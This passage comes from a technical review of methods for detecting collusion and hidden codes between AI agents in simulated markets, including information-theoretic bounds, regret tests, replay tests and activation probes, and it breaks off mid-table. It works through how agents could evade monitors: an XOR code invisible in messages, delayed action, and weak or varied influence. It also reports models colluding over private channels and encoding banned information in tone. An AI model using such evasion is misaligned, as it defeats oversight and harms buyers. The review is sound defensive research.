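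The method became useful once the team counted influence within a single frame and discarded the bursts in which nearly all the neurons fired together. When each level of activity supplied the same amount of data, reconstructions from strong bursts were no better than chance. With both changes, the method found up to 75% of the true connections at a 10% false-positive rate. In networks where nearby neurons were more likely to connect, it typically found 60%.

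Discarding bursts can create false links, as happened when a platform saved only some of two sellers' rounds. But the risk is small here because the average activity of 100 neurons depends little on any one pair.

Counting influence within a frame also makes its direction hard to recover, for the same reason that the same-turn term of directed information is symmetric. In one example, only 4% of the one-way connections ranked among the top tenth of all possible links. In 85% of those cases, the method also reported a false connection in the opposite direction.

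Stetter and colleagues then applied the method to an hour of images from a real culture. The results indicated that the neurons' connections were more clustered than in a random network, but nobody knew the true connections, so this did not validate the method. *Transfer Entropy Reconstruction and Labeling of Neuronal Connections from Simulated Calcium Imaging* (Orlandi, Stetter and colleagues, 2014) extended the method to inhibitory neurons. In simulations, the extended method reliably found both excitatory and inhibitory connections, as long as the neurons fired often enough between bursts.

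Researchers have had some success inferring real circuits. *Identifying Effective Connectivity between Stochastic Neurons with Variable-Length Memory* cites the example of a small circuit in the crab *Cancer borealis* that generates rhythmic activity.

More recent work avoids time steps. *Inferring effective networks of spiking neurons* (Shorten, Priesemann and colleagues, 2025) uses a continuous-time estimator of transfer entropy that represents spikes by the intervals between them. This description is much more compact, because a neuron that fires four times a second leaves 996 of every 1,000 one-millisecond steps empty.

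### Searching a whole network

Testing pairs separately can make a shared source look like a direct link. In one of Stetter and colleagues' simulated networks, the method reported a false link in about 20% of cases where two unconnected neurons received input from the same third neuron. *Large-scale directed network inference with multivariate transfer entropy and hierarchical statistical testing* (Novelli, Wollstadt and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that reduces such errors by searching for the smallest set of past values that predicts each target.

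Their algorithm first selects the useful values from the target's own past. It then adds past values of other nodes one at a time, choosing the one with the largest conditional transfer entropy given those already selected, and stops when the next is not significant. Finally, it removes any values that have become redundant and tests the remaining set as a whole.

With 100 nodes and five lags, each target has 495 candidate values from other nodes. The algorithm therefore compares the strongest candidate with the maximum from each of 1,000 surrogate data sets, much like the earlier test of the largest transfer entropy in a system. The threshold of 0.001 for this test is roughly equivalent to two in a million for each candidate.

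Novelli and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated networks with linear and chaotic dynamics, ranging from 10 to 100 nodes with an average of three inputs each. With 10,000 time points, on average, more than 98% of the links it reported were real, and it found more than 98% of the real links. With 1,000 points or fewer, almost all the reported links were still real, but it missed more of the real ones, especially in large networks. In a short series, finding a link was therefore much more informative than not finding one.

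These results assume that behaviour is stable and that the data include every common cause. The search can also miss influence that two sources have only in combination, because it adds one value at a time and neither source looks useful alone. Novelli and colleagues note that the randomness in their simulations makes such cases unlikely.

### The dispute over Granger tests

In 2017 Patrick Stokes and Patrick Purdon criticized the use of Granger tests in neuroscience. They examined a version that splits influence by frequency, which is useful because much brain activity is rhythmic. They argued that its estimates were unreliable and that even the true values were misleading.

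The unreliability comes from fitting the full and restricted regressions separately. When the analyst drops one series, traces of it remain in the past of the others, and capturing them fully can take infinitely many lags. Too few lags bias the estimate, while too many make it vary widely from sample to sample. Faes, Stramaglia and colleagues (2017), in *On the interpretability and computational reliability of frequency-domain Granger causality*, confirmed this with 100 repetitions of Stokes and Purdon's simulation, in which one node drives a second, which drives a third. The estimates were strongly biased with three lags, the true number, and varied greatly with 20.

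Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2017) replied in *Solved problems and remaining challenges for Granger causality analysis in neuroscience* that published methods had already solved this problem. These methods fit only the full model and derive the restricted model from it. One uses a state-space model, which summarises the past in hidden variables instead of cutting it off after a fixed number of lags. In 10,000 simulated series of 500 points, it avoided the exaggerated bias and variance. Some upward bias remained because the measure cannot be negative, but surrogate data can correct for that. Faes and colleagues also found the state-space estimates highly accurate.

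*In reply to Faes et al. and Barnett et al* (Stokes and Purdon, 2017) accepts that fitting a single model solves the estimation problem, but adds that many analysts still fit two, probably without knowing the risk. An overseer should therefore use a single-model method to measure the strength of an influence. The F test for whether any influence exists is less exposed to this problem, because if A has no influence on B, dropping A's past does not make extra lags necessary.

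The other objection is that the measure does not reflect the receiving node's own dynamics. In a second simulation, one node drives another that has a natural rhythm of 10, 30 or 50 cycles per second. The receiver behaves very differently in the three cases, but the Granger values are identical. Stokes and Purdon consider this a serious flaw because neuroscientists usually want to explain the activity they observe in the receiver.

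The same thing can happen with prices. Suppose A changes its ask at random, and B raises its own ask by 50 cents after A raises its ask by a dollar. In one market, B's increase disappears after a round. In another, 90% of it carries over from each round to the next, so the effects on B's ask in all later rounds add up to $5. If B's asks have the same random variation in both markets, the Granger value is also the same, although buyers lose far more in the second.

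Faes and colleagues consider this property reasonable, and show that an analyst can combine the measure with the receiver's overall activity to find how much of that activity came from the sender. *Solved problems for Granger causality in neuroscience* (Barnett, Barrett and Seth, 2018) argues that Granger tests measure directed information flow, not physical mechanism. Other methods model mechanisms, but can compare only a limited set of hypotheses that a researcher specifies in advance. Stokes and Purdon accept the distinction between information flow and mechanism but doubt that researchers keep to it in practice.

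Barnett and colleagues are right about estimation, and their definition of the measure is consistent, but the worry about misuse is justified. *The research progress on effective connectivity in adolescent depression*, a review of fMRI studies, states that Granger analysis "makes no assumptions", then names stationarity and linearity among its assumptions. In brain scans by Cattafesta and colleagues (2026), the Granger values fell well below the strength of the response, which is another reason for care.

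### From neurons to agents

Agent logs avoid the blood-flow problem because a platform can record the exact time of each message. But that time may not be when the agent made its decision. Suppose A and B both receive a bulletin at noon, and A takes 40 seconds to write its reply while B takes two. B will seem to lead, even if A chose its price first. A log that records when each agent received its input as well as when it sent its output would show that A took longer to reply.

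Unobserved agents can undermine these tests, but not always. Ito and colleagues' method still worked when 900 of the 1,000 neurons were missing from the data. However, no single input in that network was strong enough to make a neuron fire. A hidden bulletin that every seller follows has a much stronger effect, so the result is little evidence that the method would work when an input of that kind is missing.

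The amount of data is a harder limit. In a 30-round session of the metal market, only 25 rounds have at least five rounds before them, so matching Novelli and colleagues' 10,000 time points would take about 400 sessions. Pricing agents that run continuously could produce that much data, but the agents on the German wiki averaged fewer than five revisions each.

Neurons also do not try to hide their connections, whereas agents that wanted to avoid detection could keep their influence weak, vary its delay or change their signals during the log. In Ito and colleagues' simulation, the best method found 73% of the connections, and these carried 85% of the total connection strength, so the ones it missed were mostly weak. None of these validations measured how well a test performs against agents that try to hide their influence.

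## What a secret code hides and what it leaves visible

Sellers who expect an overseer to read their messages can agree on a code before the log begins. Suppose seller A decides in each round whether both sellers should hold their asks or cut them, and wants to tell seller B without anyone noticing. A's decision is a bit Y, which is equally likely to be 1 for "hold" or 0 for "cut". The sellers also share a secret bit K for each round, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A computes M = Y XOR K, which is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ, and posts one of two ordinary remarks to signal M. B knows K, so it can recover Y from the remark and act on it.

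| A's decision Y | Secret bit K | Message M | B's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Cut |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Cut |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Hold |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Hold |

The four rows are equally likely. Whichever remark A posts, B cuts in half of the cases and holds in the other half. The remark therefore doesn't reduce the 1 bit of uncertainty about B's action, so the remark and the action share zero bits of mutual information. For someone who knows K, the remark determines the action, and the mutual information is 1 bit.

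B's earlier actions don't help to predict its next one, because A makes a new decision in each round. The transfer entropy from A's messages to B's actions is therefore exactly zero, and neither a longer log nor a better estimator can change that. Transfer entropy did detect the coin toss that told B whether to reverse its previous move, because the log included that move, but the log doesn't include K.

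### What remains in the actions

The code is meant to make B's action depend on A's decision, Y, and it can't hide that dependence from anyone who knows Y. Y and B's action share 1 bit of information whatever K is. If A's own action also equals Y, then A's and B's actions share 1 bit, which the overseer can measure from the log. If A acts one round before B, the transfer entropy from A's actions to B's is 1 bit. If they act at the same time, the transfer entropy is zero, but the same-turn term of directed information is 1 bit.

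A less reliable code would leave less shared information in the actions. A code that had no effect on B's behaviour would leave no trace in them, but it would not harm the buyers either.

The overseer needs a record of Y or of something that reveals it. If only B acts on A's decision, B's actions look like coin tosses, and the overseer can see the dependence only by obtaining A's private notes or finding an outcome that reveals the decision, such as which seller wins the round. A match between the sellers' actions does not prove that they have a code, because a shared bulletin can produce the same match.

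A code with a fixed rule is easier to find because the message and the action share information. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) simulated 50 markets. In 20 of them, the first letter of one seller's message signaled to its partner whether to keep or lower its price. An analyst who happened to record first letters could detect this code, but they would have to guess that feature among thousands of others, and testing them all would produce many false alarms. Reading the messages for meaning did not work either. A monitor that read only the speaker's messages answered "no" in all 50 markets, and one that read every seller's messages flagged nine of the ten markets without collusion.

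### The limit on tests that read messages

A message that shares no information with B's actions can still look unusual. Suppose honest sellers post the remark "demand looks steady" in 80% of rounds. With the XOR code, A posts it in about half of them, because K is random. An overseer who doesn't know what the code means could flag any seller who posts the remark in 32 or fewer of 50 rounds. This would catch 98% of coded logs and wrongly flag 0.6% of honest ones.

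Steganography is the practice of hiding a message so that nobody can tell it exists. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, a paper first presented in 1998, treats the overseer's task as a choice between two explanations of a message, one honest and one coded. Cachin measures how well the code resists detection by the divergence (relative entropy) between the two distributions of messages:

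D = Σ P_honest(m) × ln[P_honest(m) / P_coded(m)]

The sum runs over all possible messages m. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. If the distributions are identical, D is zero and the code is perfectly secure, so an overseer who reads only the messages can do no better than guess. In the example above, D is 0.19 nats per message. If honest sellers posted the remark in 50% of rounds and a coded seller in 55%, D would be only 0.005 nats.

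The divergence limits every possible detector:

detection rate ≤ false-positive rate + √(D/2)

Ghanem applies this bound to AI agents and proves it in two steps. First, a detector flags some set of messages, so its detection rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities of any one set of messages under the two distributions. Second, the distance is at most √(D/2) by Pinsker's inequality, a standard result.

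With a divergence of 0.005, the detection rate can exceed the false-positive rate by at most 0.05. When decisions are independent, their divergences add up, so 200 decisions have a total divergence of 1 and the limit rises to about 0.71. The table compares the bound with the best possible test for sellers who post the remark in 50% or 55% of rounds, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Independent decisions | Total divergence (nats) | Most the bound allows | Best possible test |
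|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 6% | 1.1% |
| 200 | 1 | 72% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 5 | No limit | 80% |
| 2,000 | 10 | No limit | 98% |
| Any number, with a perfect code | 0 | 1% | 1% |

The best test can fall far below this upper bound, as it does here at 200 decisions. Longer logs still help a great deal against an imperfect code, but they make no difference against a perfect one. Cachin shows that for an imperfect code, when logs are very long, the share of coded logs that the best test misses shrinks exponentially with log length.

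Cachin also gives a stricter limit for an overseer that must never accuse an honest seller. Such an overseer misses at least a fraction e^(−D) of coded cases, so it can catch at most 0.5% of them from one decision and at most 63% from 200 decisions.

Ghanem shows that if the overseer sees only a fraction ρ of the messages, the possible gain shrinks to √(ρD/2). If the overseer sees a quarter of the 200 decisions, the possible gain is about 0.35, compared with 0.71 if the overseer sees all of them.

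Ghanem also argues that below some rate of hidden communication, measured in bits per round, no test of this kind does better than chance. This does not follow for logs of unlimited length. If the code is imperfect and each decision adds even a little divergence, the total keeps growing, so this frontier must fall as the log gets longer. The paper also proposes a detector, but its result tables contain placeholder numbers, so it offers no measured frontier or detection rate.

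The square root law, from research on hidden messages in images, is a more precise version of this idea. According to *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), a sender with an imperfect code who sends n images can hide only an amount proportional to √n before detection becomes nearly certain. Four times as many images could then carry only twice as much hidden information. However, according to *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013), the law depends on assumptions about which codes are realistic, and in some models the hidden amount can grow in proportion to n. Collusion may also need very little hidden information. Ghanem's planned experiments typically use one to three hidden bits per round, enough to name the winner of an auction.

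All these calculations assume that the overseer has an accurate model of how honest agents write, and Cachin calls that accuracy the crucial issue. A message that looks like random bits is perfectly secure if honest messages are random bits too, but a prison warden who saw prisoners exchanging random bits would stop them at once.

An overseer can often distinguish coded from honest messages much better by taking context into account. Suppose honest sellers post the "steady" remark in 90% of rounds when the bulletin reports steady demand and in 10% of other rounds, and that the two kinds of round are equally common. Overall they post it half the time, as does a seller using the XOR code, but the coded seller does so whatever the bulletin reports. The divergence is zero if the overseer ignores the bulletin and 0.37 nats per message if it compares rounds with the same bulletin. Cachin includes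 such outside information in the definition of security. A record of shared inputs therefore helps here, although shared inputs cause false alarms when an overseer looks for dependence between agents.

### Tests on what agents do together

The bound depends on everything the overseer compares, so a code that is undetectable in the messages alone may be obvious once the overseer also looks at the actions. Suppose honest sellers hold or cut independently, with even odds. They match in half of all rounds, while sellers using the XOR code match in every round. An overseer who flags pairs that match in seven out of seven rounds would catch every coded pair, with a false-positive rate of 0.8%. If honest sellers each follow a public bulletin 90% of the time, they match in 82% of rounds, and the overseer needs 24 matches in a row to keep the false-positive rate below 1%. If they always follow the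 bulletin, they also match in every round, so no number of matches can distinguish them from coded pairs.

Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022), in *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, proposed using the mutual information between players' actions as a general sign of collusion. They report that it detected varying levels of collusion in repeated rock-paper-scissors, and they extended the method to poker.

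Rock-paper-scissors suits such a test because the players move at the same time and honest play can be close to random. In a game with three or more players, two players who always made the same move would share 1.58 bits of information if the three moves were equally common. If they matched in half of the rounds instead of the third expected by chance, they would share only 0.085 bits. Over 50 rounds, unconnected players would show about 0.06 bits on average because small samples bias the estimate upward, which would make weak collusion hard to detect.

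Poker is a harder case because honest players respond openly to one another's bets. Their actions are dependent even without collusion, so an overseer has to know how much dependence is normal. Plain mutual information doesn't correct for this or for shared inputs. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) shows how large the effect of shared inputs can be. It trained twelve agents separately, in three groups. The agents in each group learned the same fixed rule for choosing among four actions. They never exchanged messages or shared rewards, yet agents in the same group agreed on 98.4% of actions when they received the same input. If the four actions were equally common, the actions of two such agents would have almost 1.9 bits of mutual information, out of a possible 2.

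Later measures condition on what the agents observe. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, studied agents trained to cooperate in 37 game scenarios, using the mutual information between two agents' simultaneous actions once both agents' current observations are known:

I(A's action; B's action | A's observation, B's observation)

They also measured influence over time with a form of directed information, but the agents often coordinated through simultaneous coupling rather than delayed influence. The agents were supposed to cooperate, so this is not evidence about collusion, but it suggests that an overseer who tests only for delayed influence may miss much of the coordination.

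Conditioning on current observations removes the false link between the twelve separately trained agents, but it does not remove a link between two agents that remember the same old bulletin.

Conditioning can also remove too much of the measured coupling. In the XOR example, if A's observation includes its private decision Y, then conditioning on it leaves no uncertainty about A's action, and the measured coupling falls to zero. If the overseer conditions only on public inputs, such as the bulletin and A's posted remark, the coupling is still 1 bit. To look for a secret agreement, an overseer should therefore condition on the public inputs and leave out the private ones that might contain the agreement.

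*Audit the Whisper* (2025) applies mutual information to language-model agents. According to Ghanem, its detector uses only the agents' traces, relies partly on mutual information across repeated runs, and was tested without tools and against a fixed family of codes. Ghanem's own proposal also compares runs, to test for dependence between an agent's output and an outcome such as the winner of an auction. If the output is a message and the agents use the XOR code, that dependence is zero in every run. If the output includes the agents' bids, the test may detect dependence. Shared inputs that change from run to run can create the same kind of dependence, so the comparison would have to account for them.

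Some newer detectors, such as the one in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026), avoid the problem by reading the models' internal activity, which interaction logs do not contain.

### Measuring who gains

Another approach is to ignore dependence and check whether a group of agents does better at the expense of the others. *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games* used a "collusion table" to do this for games. The table records the advantage colluding players gain, without assuming any particular pattern of play.

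*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a related test for teams of language-model agents that are supposed to work towards a common goal. The teams allocate software tickets, schedule meetings, or move patients and supplies between hospital departments. Each task is scored by adding up the agents' individual rewards.

The test compares the agents' regret, which is the extra reward an agent could have earned by choosing differently while all the others kept their choices. Coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside the suspected group minus the average regret inside it. If each of two suspected agents could have earned 1 more point with a different ticket, and each of the other four could have earned 4 more, the coalition advantage is 4 − 1 = 3. The calculation doesn't use messages, so even a perfect code doesn't affect it.

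In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents in each team a private channel and compared the results with a control in which all messages were public. They tested 19 models, with ten random seeds and two runs per seed. A language-model judge scored the messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

| Instructions to the two agents | Models whose coalition advantage rose | Models whose judge score rose by at least 1 |
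|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with no mention of collusion | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Maximise your combined reward | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude when they have a private channel, even if nobody asks them to. The count in the table only weakly supports this. If the channel had no effect and each model's advantage was equally likely to rise or fall, it would rise for 11 or more of the 19 models 32% of the time. The count ignores the size of each change, which the paper tests separately. The result is much clearer when the models are instructed to maximise the pair's combined reward, since 15 or more would show a rise by chance only 1% of the time.

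There is also a possible innocent explanation for the behavior of the agents with ordinary instructions. In one private message, an agent says which task it is claiming and suggests that its partner pick another to avoid duplicates. Two agents with an extra channel can plan better than the rest, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of additional communication.

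The judge and the regret measure often disagreed. Across the 19 models, coalition advantage and judge score had a weak negative correlation, −0.24 with ordinary instructions and −0.14 with instructions to maximise the pair's reward. With so few models, neither figure is distinguishable from zero. Some agents planned in their messages to collude but then did not collude in their actions, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". An overseer who read only the messages would count those agents as colluding, even though their results would not show it.

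Results can also fail to reveal poorly executed collusion. In some ticket experiments, agents that used claims of authority or offers of favours to persuade others had up to 2.8 times as much regret as a coalition that used no persuasion, because they converged on the same task. Coalition advantage measures whether collusion benefited the colluders, so a low value does not rule out attempted collusion.

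Total performance is an even less reliable sign. In the hospital task, Nakamura and colleagues told some coalitions to benefit themselves without changing the team's total reward. When the coalition included the agent that controlled shared supplies, it usually gained an advantage, yet overall regret stayed at the normal level, between 0.04 and 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. When coalitions tried to reduce the total reward instead, overall regret rose to between 0.16 and 0.30.

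Shared inputs are less of a problem for this method than for mutual information, because two agents that act alike raise no suspicion unless they also do better than the others. The control runs also help because they use the same tasks and instructions and differ only in the channel. But an overseer of a working system rarely has control runs, and an agent with a better position or more useful skills may have an advantage without colluding.

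Nakamura and colleagues also assume that the auditor knows which agents belong to the coalition. A team of six has only 15 pairs, but a system of 100 agents has 4,950, and an overseer who tested them all would face the same multiple-testing problem as with transfer entropy. Other tasks may also lack an agreed score from which to calculate regret.

### The steganographic gap

If two agents share a code, one of them can learn something from a message that other readers cannot. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, turn this difference into a measure. They compare a Receiver, which may know the code, with a Sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that does not. Both perform the same task with and without the message, and the auditor measures how much the message helps each of them:

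usable information = best score with the message − best score without it

steganographic gap = Receiver's usable information − Sentinel's usable information

In the XOR example, the task is to predict A's decision Y. Without the remark, the Receiver and the Sentinel are each right 50% of the time. With it, a Receiver that knows K is right 100% of the time, while the Sentinel is still right 50% of the time. The usable information is 50 percentage points for the Receiver and zero for the Sentinel, so the gap is 50 points. Dividing by the Receiver's usable information gives a normalised gap of 1, so the Sentinel can use none of the information that the Receiver can. The gap is as large as it can be even though the code is perfect in Cachin's sense.

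The size of the gap depends more on how useful the hidden information is than on how much of it there is. A single bit can produce a large gap if B uses it to decide whether to cut its price. A long hidden message that does not help with the task produces no gap.

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on models that reason in writing, so the same model was both sender and receiver. In one experiment, a model had to track a coin through a series of flips. One version reasoned in plain words, another used two codewords for heads and tails, and a third used four.

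| Receiver | Sentinel | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four codewords | Plain words | 0.92 |
| Four codewords | Two codewords | 0.29 |
| Two codewords | Plain words | 0.70 |

When Receiver and Sentinel were the same version, the gap was about zero. In the last two rows, the Sentinel lacked two codewords each time but the gap differed, so the number of unknown codewords is a poor guide to the gap. An overseer has to measure what the Sentinel can work out. Giving the Sentinel more time to reason also reduced the gap, because it began to decode the codewords by itself.

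The choice of Sentinel can distort the result in either direction. A positive gap may mean only that the Sentinel is less capable than the Receiver. In another experiment, the gap was negative because a small Sentinel did worse than the Receiver without help and so benefited more from readable text. Anwar and colleagues suggest using several Sentinels of different ability. If the gap persists with highly capable ones, a hidden code becomes a more likely explanation.

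A message can carry a hidden signal even when the gap is zero. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide on them from the summary alone. In the training data the applicant's nationality determined the decision, but training penalised the model for mentioning nationality. The model learned to write positively about applicants it would accept and negatively about the others. The Sentinel could predict the decisions from the summaries as accurately as the Receiver, at 88%, so there was no positive gap. Any capable model could read the signal in the tone, but a human overseer who did not look for it might miss it.

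The auditor also has to choose the right task. In one test, a simple cipher scrambled the words in a model's reasoning but left the numbers readable. The gap was near zero when the task was to find the answer to a math problem, and large when the task was to tell whether the text mentioned being evaluated. An auditor who tests whether A's remarks help predict demand could find no gap even if A is using them to tell B exactly what to charge.

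The Receiver may also deliberately do badly on the auditor's task, which makes the gap look smaller. Anwar and colleagues argue that this is hard to do convincingly, because the Receiver would have to match the ability of a Sentinel it may know nothing about. Another limit is that the gap misses information the Receiver will use only much later.

The greatest practical obstacle for an auditor with only a log is access to the Receiver, B. To measure the gap, the auditor has to show B the message in a controlled setting where B has whatever private knowledge it needs to decode it. If that knowledge is in B's prompt, an auditor who has the prompt may be able to read the code directly, so the measure is more useful when the code is in B's weights. If another company runs B, the auditor may have neither its prompt nor its weights.

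A positive gap also doesn't show that B takes part in any collusion. Denamganaï points out that the gap measures what a model can decode when asked, and that it can be positive even if no partner acts on the code. B might understand A's instruction to hold its price but not follow it. An overseer can test whether B acts on the message in its own task by replaying B's logged prompt with the message changed.

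## Replaying the log with a changed message

A language-model agent's next move depends only on the model, its prompt and random sampling, so an overseer with the model and the prompt can rerun the move. In a replay test, the overseer takes a prompt that seller B received during the session, changes one thing in it, such as seller A's message, and reruns B to see whether it acts differently.

Replaying the log with a changed message avoids the main causes of false alarms in passive tests. A passive test has to compare different rounds, in which the cost bulletin, the prices and B's own recent asks also differ. A replay keeps all of these the same, whether or not the overseer knows that they matter. It also separates the effect of A's message from that of the rest of B's prompt, which a passive test that conditions on the full prompt cannot do.

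Replaying can expose even the XOR code if the secret bit K is in B's prompt. When the overseer swaps A's remark for the other one and leaves K unchanged, B switches between holding and cutting every time, even though the remarks and actions in the log share no information.

### Signalling and listening

The idea comes from research on agents that learn to communicate. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish positive signalling, where an agent's messages depend on what it observes or does, from positive listening, where a message changes another agent's behaviour. They trained pairs of agents to play simple games in which they could send messages. Some agents' messages gave information about their own next action but had no effect on the other agent. Someone who compared the messages only with the sender's actions would have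 wrongly concluded that the agents were communicating.

Mutual information can also miss real influence. Suppose A picks one of two actions at random and truthfully announces it, and B picks whichever reply pays best. The payoffs change randomly from game to game, so over the whole log B responds to each announcement with both actions equally often. The mutual information between the announcement and B's action is therefore zero, even though B takes every announcement into account. Lowe and colleagues avoid this by calculating the mutual information separately for each game, using how B would respond to every message A could have sent, and then averaging over the games. In this example, B's best reply depends on the announcement in half of the games, so the average is half a bit.

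Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a similar comparison as a training reward. An agent earned extra reward if its action or message changed the probabilities of another agent's next action, compared with their average over the alternatives the first agent could have chosen. In expectation, this reward maximises the mutual information between the agents' actions. The reward improved cooperation in two apple-collecting games and also produced a code that nobody had designed. One agent learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so a neighbour could infer from its movements whether there was an apple out of view.

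### Comparing the partner with an outsider

An honest seller might cut its ask after A remarks that demand is falling, so B's reaction to a message is not in itself evidence of a secret code. In October 2026 Denamganaï published a replay test that tries to isolate the reaction to a code. The test rewords A's message without changing its meaning. It also puts an outsider in B's place, a fresh copy of B's model that receives B's prompt without the private instructions, memory and notes. If the wording contains a code, rewording the message should change B's behaviour but not the outsider's. Lowe and colleagues advise against the simpler method of blanking messages because it gives the agent an input unlike those it normally receives.

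For each logged turn, the test collects five replies to the original message and five to the reworded one, from B and from the outsider. It sorts the replies by whether the seller lowers, holds, raises or withdraws its ask, and measures how far two sets of replies differ by their total variation distance:

distance = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|

Here p(a) and q(a) are the shares of replies in category a in the two sets. The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the sets have no category in common.

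With only five replies in each set, some difference will arise by luck. A seller that is equally likely to hold or cut will show an average distance of about 0.25 between two sets of replies to the same message, while a seller that always holds will show none. A more random listener would therefore seem more sensitive to wording. To correct for this noise floor, Denamganaï collects another five replies to the original message and subtracts the distance between the two unchanged sets:

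reaction to wording = distance(original, reworded) − distance(original, original repeated)

gap = B's reaction − outsider's reaction

Suppose B holds in all five replies to the original message, in four of the five repeats, and in one of the five replies to the reworded message, and cuts in the rest. The distance from the original replies is 0.8 for the reworded message and 0.2 for the repeats, so B's reaction is the difference, 0.6. If the outsider raises its ask every time, its reaction is zero, and the gap between B and the outsider is 0.6. The published figures are averages over 40 turns.

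### Results from five kinds of market

The experiment used a smaller version of the metal market, in which three sellers and three buyers, all running on DeepSeek v4-flash, traded for ten hours. Each of the five conditions had ten markets, and one condition had no collusion. In the other four, A and B were secret partners who shared an interest in their combined profit, and the conditions differed in what A's messages contained. In the code, a message beginning with S meant "hold your ask" and one beginning with L meant "lower it". In one condition, A also stated an intention in plain words, which agreed with the letter in some hours and contradicted it in others.

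| Condition | Gap (95% interval) | Markets flagged by a monitor reading all sellers' messages |
|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 9 of 10 |
| Joint reward, neutral messages | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 10 of 10 |
| Joint reward, openly stated intention | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 10 of 10 |
| Code alone | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 6 of 10 |
| Code, stated intention agrees | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.64) | 9 of 10 |
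| Code, stated intention contradicts | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.74) | 9 of 10 |

The last two rows cover different hours of the same ten markets. The gap was large wherever there was a code and close to zero elsewhere. With the code alone, the gap came entirely from B, whose reaction in the first run was 0.62 while the outsider's was zero. The figure of 0.59 is from a repeat in which the outsider also knew B's previous ask, so the result doesn't depend on the outsider lacking that information. The gap can stay below 1 even if B always obeys the code, because a reworded message may begin with neither S nor L, and then B decides for itself.

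The result for openly stated intentions is the most concerning, because its interval only just reaches zero. A negative gap means the outsider reacted more to the rewording than B did. Imperfect rewording may partly explain this, since the model that checked the later markets' 160 rewordings flagged nine as changing the meaning.

A zero gap would also mean little if the outsider ignored messages. To check this, Denamganaï replayed each prompt with other messages A could have sent. The outsider's reaction to the stated intention was only 0.05, with an interval that barely excluded zero. The outsider usually raised its ask whatever A wrote, so a different message could rarely change the category of its reply. Sorting its replies relative to its typical ask gave a clearer reaction of 0.14. With this sorting, the gaps were at least 0.39 with a code and between −0.05 and 0.05 without one.

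The monitor, Claude Haiku 5.5, raised its nine alarms in the markets without collusion because the unscripted sellers talked openly about price floors. Nobody had told these sellers to collude, but competitors who discuss price floors are arguably colluding, so some of the nine may not be false alarms. The monitor did not help find the code. It flagged fewer markets with the code alone than with no collusion, and it never named A and B as the pair.

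The replays were fairly faithful. When Denamganaï replayed unchanged prompts, the most common reply matched the logged action in 84% of turns in the earlier markets and 92% in the later ones. The check that the rewordings kept the original meaning is weaker. The model that did the checking had recognised only 13 of 16 test pairs with the same meaning, and one more mistake would have put it below the required 80%. The same model wrote the rewordings, so it could have missed its own errors.

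### What the partner-outsider test misses

The experiment was close to the easiest case for the test. A's messages came from a script of eight remarks, B had explicit instructions to follow the code, and Denamganaï chose a first-letter code because rewording destroys it. The results show that the test can detect a code that B follows, in one market and with one model, but not that an agent would invent such a code or that the test would detect one that agents developed during training.

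The test cannot detect a code that relies on meaning. If A mentions the weather to signal a cut, a faithful rewording still mentions the weather and B still cuts. The test also misses the XOR code, because A signals by choosing which of two remarks to post. Swapping the remarks would reveal the code, but it would also change the meaning, which gives even an honest seller a reason to react. B might also react more than the outsider simply because it trusts A more.

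Replaying the log also cannot detect tacit collusion, because there is no coordinating message to change. The gap was near zero when A and B had a joint reward but exchanged only neutral remarks. An overseer would have to change a price instead, as in the forced price cut that revealed punishment by Q-learning programs.

The outsider runs on B's model, so it would understand any convention stored in the shared weights, and the gap would shrink. Denamganaï suggests adding an outsider from another provider. The test also edits only A's latest message, so colluders who knew this could evade the test by agreeing that B should act on each message an hour late. Denamganaï warns that colluders could also defeat the test by authenticating their messages. This may not work, because B would still obey the original message and not the altered one, and the test measures that difference.

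A positive gap shows that B acts on something private in A's wording, though it could be something harmless, such as an agreed abbreviation for a delivery date.

Testing one turn takes 46 replies, including those that check whether the outsider listens, so a sample of 40 turns takes 1,840. That is practical for a platform that runs all the agents. Getting access to B's full logged prompts and the same model is harder, and is also the main obstacle to measuring the steganographic gap. An overseer who has the prompts may not need the test for a code like this one, since B's notes mentioned it in all 40 turns sampled from the first run with the code alone. The test would be more useful when the prompts do not explain the code in plain words.

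### What activations add

An overseer who runs the models can also read their activations. Rose and colleagues created a benchmark for this, NARCBench, which first appeared in April 2026. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, on activations from committee discussions in which two of four agents had secret instructions to steer the vote. The probe scores each agent by how much its activations resemble a colluder's. One detector takes the highest score. Another subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, so scores of 3.0, 2.6, 0.4 and 0.2 give 2.8 − 0.3 = 2.5. A third measures how similar the agents' activations are to one another, without using the scores.

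Rose and colleagues tested five such methods, without retraining, on the blackjack game with secret signals and on six kinds of office work, such as code review and news writing. For each model, the table gives the AUROC of the best and worst methods, as reported in the latest version of the paper.

| Model | Blackjack, best | Blackjack, worst | Office work, best | Office work, worst |
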